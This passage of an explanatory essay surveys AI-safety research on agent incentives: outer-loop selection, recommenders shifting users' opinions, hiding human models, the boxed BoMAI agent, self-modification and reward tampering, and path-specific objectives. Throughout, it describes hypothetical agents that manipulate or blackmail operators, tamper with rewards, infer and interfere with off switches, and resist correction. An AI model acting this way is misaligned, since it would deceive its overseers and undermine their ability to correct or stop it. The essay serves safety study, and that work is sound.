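We can be certain that the recommender with two running averages has no variable for opinions, because we can read everything it stores. For a trained network, the usual evidence is that a probe failed to find the object, which is much weaker because the network may encode the object in a form the probe can't read. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network and still could not say what 21 of them did.

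Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that probes pick up channels that merely correlate with their network's plan as well as those that produce it. They tried to make the network choose a different move by changing what it had stored about the player's path. They succeeded 53.2% of the time when they changed the channels they had identified, but only 20.7% of the time when they used probes.

Some agents might use a model without storing one. A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a forum post about whether successful agents must contain models, describes such a procedure. The agent starts with a rough plan and generates several possible models of the world. It adjusts the plan to do better in each model, giving more weight to those that fit its observations, then discards the models and repeats. Someone who searched the agent's memory afterwards would find a plan that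 took account of the ball but no description of the ball.

According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), parts of the world models of agents built on language models are usually spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controller code. Removing an object from one of these leaves the others unchanged.

It is more reliable to check what information reaches the agent. If none of its inputs or rewards carry information about an object, the agent can't keep track of what the object is doing. But an agent that never observes an object directly may still learn about it from its effects. In one experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, the network could see only the square it was standing on, so it never saw its partner. It still averaged 9.43 soups per episode with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for a network that had trained with only one partner. They take this as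 evidence that the network had learned to model its partners. The evidence is indirect, since the scores show that the network adapted but not what it stored.

A recommender could come to represent opinions in the same way. Whether a reader clicks on a provocative post gives only about 0.045 bits of information about whether that reader is extreme, but the information accumulates over many posts. If readers keep clicking at the same rates, 10 clicks on 20 provocative posts are 87 times as probable from an extreme reader as from any other. A recommender that stored each reader's clicks could therefore learn the equivalent of a variable for opinions.

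### Rewards from an outer loop

An agent too simple to contain a model can still learn to control something if the training process favours agents that control it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change the data they will later receive. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, however much training and capacity it had. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

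In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but loses one point at the next step. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so they expected it to defect. The whole policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting, so it cannot contain a model of how the current choice affects the next reward.

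With this training alone, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which several agents learn side by side. At regular intervals, the outer loop ranks the agents by their reward at the last step of the interval, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

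The outer loop can favour cooperation even if it compares the agents after every step. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its latest reward is likely to be 0, while the latest reward of an agent that usually defects is likely to be −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, although neither agent has any reason of its own to cooperate.

In another test, the learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so its most accurate predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first one stops varying at the next step. If the first has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from the error at the next step. The learner receives no inputs and consists only of its two predictions. It predicted close to zero with ordinary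 training, but with the outer loop and a large population, it often predicted more than 0.5 for the second quantity and so controlled a variable that it had no way of representing.

An outer loop is not always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs of the cooperation test, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly experienced defecting right after defecting and cooperating right after cooperating. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close, although defecting always gave a higher reward at the current step.

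To remove incentives like these, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though some small populations still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and people who like what they see use the service more. They ran 20 trials with and without an outer loop that compared 20 recommenders every ten steps. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop increased these changes above 60% accuracy and reduced them below that. Rotating the recommenders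 did not work well here. The influence on users was built into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can exploit such influence, but not how large the effect would be in a real service.

A company can act as an outer loop if it keeps whichever version of its recommender got the most clicks last month. Suppose opinions in the earlier example took a week to change. A recommender that learned only from the first week would show calm posts, which have a 30% click rate, rather than provocative posts, which have a 20% rate. A version that always showed provocative posts would get 20% in the first week and 44% in each of the next three, for an average of 38%. The company would keep this second version, even if nobody there knew it had changed anyone's opinions.

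This kind of selection works only for circumstances that have already come up. Commenters on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* discuss a virus that makes a whole population cough without having a model of anything. One replies that a virus that did not evolve would lose this control as people became immune or invented vaccines. An agent that could model immunity might prepare for it.

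### Objects in the way

In all these cases, something rewards the agent for its effect on an object, but an agent can also affect an object without any such reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects examples from ordinary products. A self-driving car may pass all its safety tests and still drive through puddles at full speed, soaking pedestrians. If its model has no variable for wet pedestrians, it will do this to save one second. Even if slowing down took no extra time, the car would have no incentive to slow down.

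In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may cause this kind of damage while doing its task as well as possible, given the information it has. Some side effects are unavoidable, for example if every road to the destination has puddles.

Designers leave side effects out of a model for several reasons. They can't easily think of every side effect in advance, and people disagree about which ones matter. Products also end up in places unlike those where their makers tested them. For example, the makers of one robot vacuum discovered only after they had started selling it in Asia that it could catch the hair of someone lying on the floor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that incomplete data or a partial view of the surroundings can make a world model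 fail without any attack on it.

Language models that simulate environments also miss many side effects. *GlobeBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model updates every part of a simulated environment that an action should change. The median pass rate among 18 general-purpose models was 39.1%. Qwen-AgentWorld, which specialises in simulating environments, passed 15 of 32 items (46.9%), but the difference is not statistically significant. An agent that planned with any of these models would often fail to foresee the side effects of its actions.

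Adding the missing object to an agent's model is not enough to give the agent an incentive to control it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that can detect the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that anyone minds. The robot's model needs both a variable for the scratch and a link from that variable to the robot's utility.

A more complete model can also give an agent new incentives to interfere. Self-driving cars in Boston used to stop for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The cars' software treated the birds as obstacles and did not model that edging forward would startle them. Engineers later added this to the model, which gave the cars an incentive to frighten the birds. This is only an anecdote, but the cars behaved as the thesis predicts both before and after the change.

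In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that it mistook her hair for dust. This case is harder for the thesis because the robot may have had no variable for hair, but it had an incentive to pick up anything it classified as dust. So an agent can have an incentive to act on an object that its model includes only under the wrong description.

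Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that an algorithm with no incentive to change people's preferences does not thereby have an incentive to preserve them. They often consider this an advantage, because an algorithm that tried to preserve people's preferences might stop them from changing their minds in response to good arguments. But an algorithm with no incentive to preserve people's preferences may also change them by accident.

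### A narrower thesis

The thesis therefore needs two qualifications. An agent has no incentive to control an object if its model does not include the object under any description, and if nothing that shaped the agent's model or policy depended on how its actions affected the object. The influences on the model and policy include real-world rewards, the model's training data, any outer training loop, and people's decisions about which version to keep.

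Suppose engineers give a delivery robot a fixed map that shows corridors but no balls, and the robot plans its routes entirely from the map. The robot has no incentive to push a ball out of a corridor, even if the ball makes it late every day. It also has no incentive to avoid the ball, so it may drive into the ball. Suppose the engineers then build ten versions that respond differently to getting stuck, and each week replace the slowest with copies of the fastest. If versions that push harder get through sooner, the engineers will end up with robots that push balls aside, although the map still shows no balls.

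## Designs that leave part of the world out

A delivery robot whose fixed map shows no balls has no incentive to push balls around, as long as nobody selects for robots that do. Researchers have proposed using gaps like this on purpose to stop AI systems from manipulating people, taking over their own rewards or resisting correction. Some proposals keep the system ignorant of whatever it should leave alone. Others let the system know about it, but arrange the system's situation or the way it scores its plans so that it gains nothing by interfering.

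### Machines that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask safety researchers to put more work into AI systems without human models. They define a human model as anything that represents what people want, approve of or do, such as a network that predicts whether people would approve of a plan.

The main argument for leaving reviewers out of an AI system's model is that its work can then be checked more reliably. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers test it on invented cities before trusting it with the real one. If the system knows nothing about its reviewers, it can't try to impress them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it models the reviewers, it may have found a design that suits them better than the passengers.

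For example, suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the system has learned what impresses reviewers, and they approve 60% of its bad designs. They still approve 18 good designs but also 48 bad ones, so only 27% of the approved designs are good, although the reviewers are as careful as before.

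Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains without human models. If engineers reject flawed designs and keep adjusting the system until its designs pass, their adjustments form an outer loop that favours whatever fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to matter less because it acts less often.

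Their second argument is that bugs could do less harm in a system that doesn't model people. If a programmer reverses the sign of the objective by mistake, a puzzle-solving system will be bad at puzzles, but a system with an accurate model of what people want might pursue the opposite. A good model of human psychology also makes it easier to deceive people and get past their security, so a system without one lacks some of the ability to manipulate people, as well as the incentive.

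The essay acknowledges that it is hard to specify a useful task completely without relying on the system to work out what people mean. Even a system that could prove any theorem would not obviously make the future go well. The task itself also gives the system information about people. A transit network is for people, so any description of the problem partly describes them, and a set of puzzles contains information about whoever wrote it. The transit planner needs some of this information, because without a model of passengers it can't foresee that they will crowd onto a narrow platform.

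Another objection is that avoiding human models may mean giving up a safety measure. If people inspect a system's reasoning and reward the reasoning they approve of, the system learns about people from their approval. Engineers who want to prevent this might have to judge only the system's results, and could miss reasoning that would cause trouble later.

The proposal is more promising for physics and engineering than for marketing. A system that predicts how proteins fold needs to know very little about people, so comments on its reasoning might be its main source of information about them. But a system that writes advertisements has to model people no matter how its designers train it.

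### What a capable learner works out for itself

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Language models are trained on text made by people, but their developers can still try to remove particular subjects. They can filter documents out of the training data to try to stop a variable from forming, or try to remove an existing variable by "unlearning", which means altering a trained network so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge.

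A model may be able to infer what was removed from its training data from the documents that remain. Suppose developers delete every document that mentions an off switch, but keep accounts of power cuts and of companies shutting down servers for maintenance. A model that learns that computers need electricity and that people control the supply could infer in one step that people could turn it off.

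Text in the prompt can also supply the missing information. If an agent's instructions include a manual that describes the switch, the agent can take the switch into account for the rest of the task, even if its developers removed that information from the training data. An agent with access to the internet might find the manual on its own.

What a model knows is different from what it tries to do. Suppose a filtered model scores 25% on four-option questions about its shutdown procedure, the same as guessing. The score is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if something kept interrupting its work. The coffee-fetching robot learned to avoid the lobby even though it couldn't have answered such questions either.

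Researchers could measure behaviour by giving the model a task that a shutdown would interrupt, putting the switch within its reach and counting how often it interferes. They could compare the result with that of an unfiltered model, then repeat the test with the manual in the prompt. If the filtered model interfered rarely without the manual and often with it, the filter would have removed knowledge without changing the model's goals.

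The general objection to these proposals is that a capable learner will infer what its designers hid. The theorems about competence support this objection, since an agent that can achieve enough goals that take many steps must encode how the relevant part of the world works. Deployment also gives a system many chances to learn. If one robot has a 1% chance each day of seeing something that reveals the off switch, its chance of finding out is 26% within 30 days and 97% within a year. A thousand robots that share what they learn would almost certainly find out on the first day.

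A narrow system's ignorance can still protect people if the system never gets evidence of what its model leaves out. But a design that is safe only because the system has failed to notice something becomes less safe as the system improves.

### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that never observes the world outside its room. They expect an advanced enough agent to infer that the outside world exists anyway, so they try to make sure that it has nothing to gain there.

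In the design, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent is "myopic" because it tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode.

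The agent can influence the outside world through what the operator does after leaving, but by then it has received all the rewards it cares about. The only path through the outside world is:

this episode's actions → outside world → later episodes' rewards.

The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the outside world because no causal path leads through it to the current episode's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent might gain by taking over the world and setting its own reward, but BoMAI would not, because that reward would come after the current episode had ended.

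The room has to block every other way for information to get out. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums in between and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They think a country or a large company could afford it.

However, the operator is inside the room and decides the reward, so the agent has an incentive to control the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would aim for convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. They consider this fairly harmless because people can learn from being fooled. For example, after discovering a flaw in one proposal, a team of operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail.

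They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat, because it doesn't care what happens outside. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This works for threats that the operator recognises, but the operator could still carry out a plan that seems useful and turns out to be harmful, and the agent would have no reason to prevent that harm.

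### Why the room is not enough

The argument so far describes the agent's true situation, but the agent plans with a model that it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer stores the rewards in memory, and memory can change. The agent might consider two hypotheses:

- its reward is the number the operator enters
- its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell.

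If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Under the second hypothesis, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that eventually alters the memory cell. The agent's own diagram would then have a path through the outside world to the current episode's reward, although the true diagram has none. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with the right properties does not guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave well.

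One design makes the agent favour models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. The agent considers every world-model that a computer program could express, and each program works in two phases. During an episode, the program predicts observations and rewards using only ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot output predictions.

A program for the first hypothesis can wait until the episode is over to work out what has happened in the outside world. A program for the second has to work out how an action will affect the outside world before it can predict the reward, which should take more memory during the episode. Cohen and colleagues therefore make a program's initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ measures the program's memory use. A smaller β penalizes memory use more heavily.

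Suppose the second program needs 20 more cells than the first. If β is 1/2 and the programs are otherwise equally likely, the first starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. The ratio stays the same as long as both programs make the same predictions. The agent plans with only the most probable model, so it ignores the second program. An agent that averaged over its models would still give tampering about a one-in-a-million chance of working, and might try it if doing so had no downside.

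A smaller β gives more protection but slows learning. If the true model needs 100 more cells than a cruder one, the agent won't adopt the true model until the evidence favours it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ if β is 1/2, or 10²⁰⁰ if β is 1/100.

### What the safety theorem needs

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that the agent's actions can't affect through the outside world during the episode. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

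The theorem requires the true environment to be among the models the agent considers. This makes the agent impossible to run, because it has to consider too many programs, including a simulation of the entire world. The design is presented as a theoretical guide for practical systems. The analysis also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that any model that is accurate enough but not benign must need more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Cohen and colleagues argue that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. The assumption would fail if a model could simplify the room slightly, use the memory saved for a crude and false rule about the outside world, and still be accurate enough.

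As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning problems. For each, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and estimated its memory from the width of its widest layer. The table shows five of the ten.

| Environment | Numbers describing the state | Width of network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
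| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments generally needed wider networks. But the two walking tasks have states of the same size and their networks differ by a factor of four, so something other than size also matters. The assumption concerns a single environment with and without an extra part, but these results mostly compare different environments. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest testing the single-environment comparison next.

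The theorem also gives no bound on when the agent's models will become benign. Early on, a human mentor sometimes takes over for whole episodes, with a probability that is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn and that falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They argue informally that the early period is also safe, because the agent would quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

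One variant relies more directly on the agent's model. The agent tries to give the operator information that improves the operator's forecasts, and a log records which of the forecast events happened. The agent might want to rig the log. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having the agent predict the log as a sequence that its actions cannot affect. The agent knows about the log and cares about it, but nobody has to hide the log, because the agent's method of prediction leaves out any link from its actions to the log, whatever it observes.

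### Agents that do not foresee changes to themselves

An agent's model can also leave out the agent itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose actions can change their own policy or goal. In one example, a chess program plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command that replaces its goal with one that gives the highest score whatever happens.

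They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either | In favour | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | Against | Resists correction |

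A hedonistic chess program would enter the command. A realistic one would not, because it would foresee that its future self would stop trying to win. An ignorant one would have no preference.

The proof for the ignorant agent has the same form as the argument about the demon, with a new policy in place of the unseen particles. The agent assumes its present policy will choose all its future actions. Suppose two actions have the same effect on the world, but one also installs a new policy. The agent predicts the same future for both and judges it by the same goal, so it gives them the same score.

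Suppose a delivery robot can make 10 deliveries a day by a long route. It could make 12 by a short route, but a magnet on the way will scramble its program during the first trip. An ignorant robot expects 12 deliveries and takes the short route. A realistic robot expects at most one delivery that way, so it takes the long route.

If the magnet is replaced with a workshop where engineers will reprogram the robot to tidy shelves, the ignorant robot drives in, as the engineers want, and the realistic robot stays away. The same gap in its model that makes the ignorant robot easy to ruin also makes it easy to correct. But it has no reason to seek correction, so it would drive past the workshop if the long route were faster.

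Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that if an agent might find a way to modify itself, it must be able to predict the consequences. But their realistic agents will resist designers who want to fix a badly specified goal. They may also remove their own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the score they expect.

An agent can behave like the ignorant one even if its model leaves nothing out. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that the model could include self-modification while the agent's method of scoring plans ignored how self-modification would affect its later choices. The objection about capable learners doesn't apply to this design, because nothing the agent discovered would change how it scores plans.

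### When people correct the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to agents whose rewards people may need to correct. In its example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward starts out favouring rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the program by stepping on certain squares.

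A standard agent steps on the squares that change its reward function until both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both. To prevent this, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues have the agent judge every future state by its current reward function, so it can't raise its score by changing the function. However, if the agent currently favours rocks and foresees that the user will correct it, it walks around the user so that it can keep collecting rocks.

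The alternative, called a "TI-ignoring" agent, plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It ignores time-inconsistency, which is the change in its preferences when the reward function changes. It neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares. In the researchers' layout, it passes the user, gets the correction and collects diamonds.

The good result depends partly on where the user stands. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the user's true preferences as unknown and tries to learn them. This agent goes to the user as soon as possible. But an agent that seeks information may get it by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

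The TI-ignoring agent provably has no incentive to influence its reward function under two assumptions. The reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world, and rewards must depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. The first assumption would fail if people or other programs could read the reward function. The agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

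An agent that foresees changes to its reward function will protect it from accidents and also from its user. A TI-ignoring agent will do neither, so whether to use one depends on whether accidental changes or resistance to the user is the greater danger. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of a similar method called SARSA may take them into account.

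### Keeping the variable and removing its use

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this approach. It focuses on "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. A reward for the right beliefs is hard to write, and an agent that tries to change beliefs can easily do harm. The paper's agent has a variable for the delicate thing but gets no credit for any benefit that comes from changing it.

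To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and work out what value the delicate variable Z would have after it. They then calculate

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)],

which is the utility expected if the agent takes action a but Z turns out as it would have after the default.

In the earlier recommender example, making mild posts the default works like rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted from a moderate user's original opinions. The designers score both kinds of post as if the user stayed moderate, so the recommender shows mild posts.

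The recommender's behavior depends on which posts are the default. If inflammatory posts were the default, the designers would score both kinds as if the user were angry. Mild posts would score 5 and inflammatory posts 15, so the recommender would show inflammatory posts and make the user angry. It would still have no incentive to change the user's opinions, because its score would be based on an angry user whichever posts it showed.

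Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how the delicate variable changes by itself, or hold the variable at its present value. The first is the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. Beyond a single step, designers generally need further assumptions to determine from experiments what the score should be.

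In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long path.

But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Its model includes the person's position, so it can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. It also has no incentive to pull the person out.

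Farquhar and colleagues then used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' interests as delicate and ran each method with 100 random seeds. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and all three kinds of default worked about equally well. Rotating recommenders among different groups of users, the remedy from the original study, slowed the change at first but led to more change by the end.

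None of the methods stopped people's interests from changing. Even a recommender that chose articles at random altered them somewhat, and accurate recommenders altered them faster because they kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. But they have no way to prove stability, and they give an example where it would be absent. If the most interesting articles for a certain user are also the most radicalising, a recommender designed only to interest the user will radicalise them as a side effect.

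Unlike an agent that has to stay ignorant, an agent with a path-specific objective can become safer as its model improves, because a better model gives a better estimate of what would have happened by default. But its designers have to know which variable to hold fixed. In the simulation, they could read users' interests from a table, but a recommender trained on real clicks may spread the equivalent information across thousands of unlabelled numbers. If the designers hold only some of those numbers fixed, the recommender can still gain by changing users' opinions through the rest.
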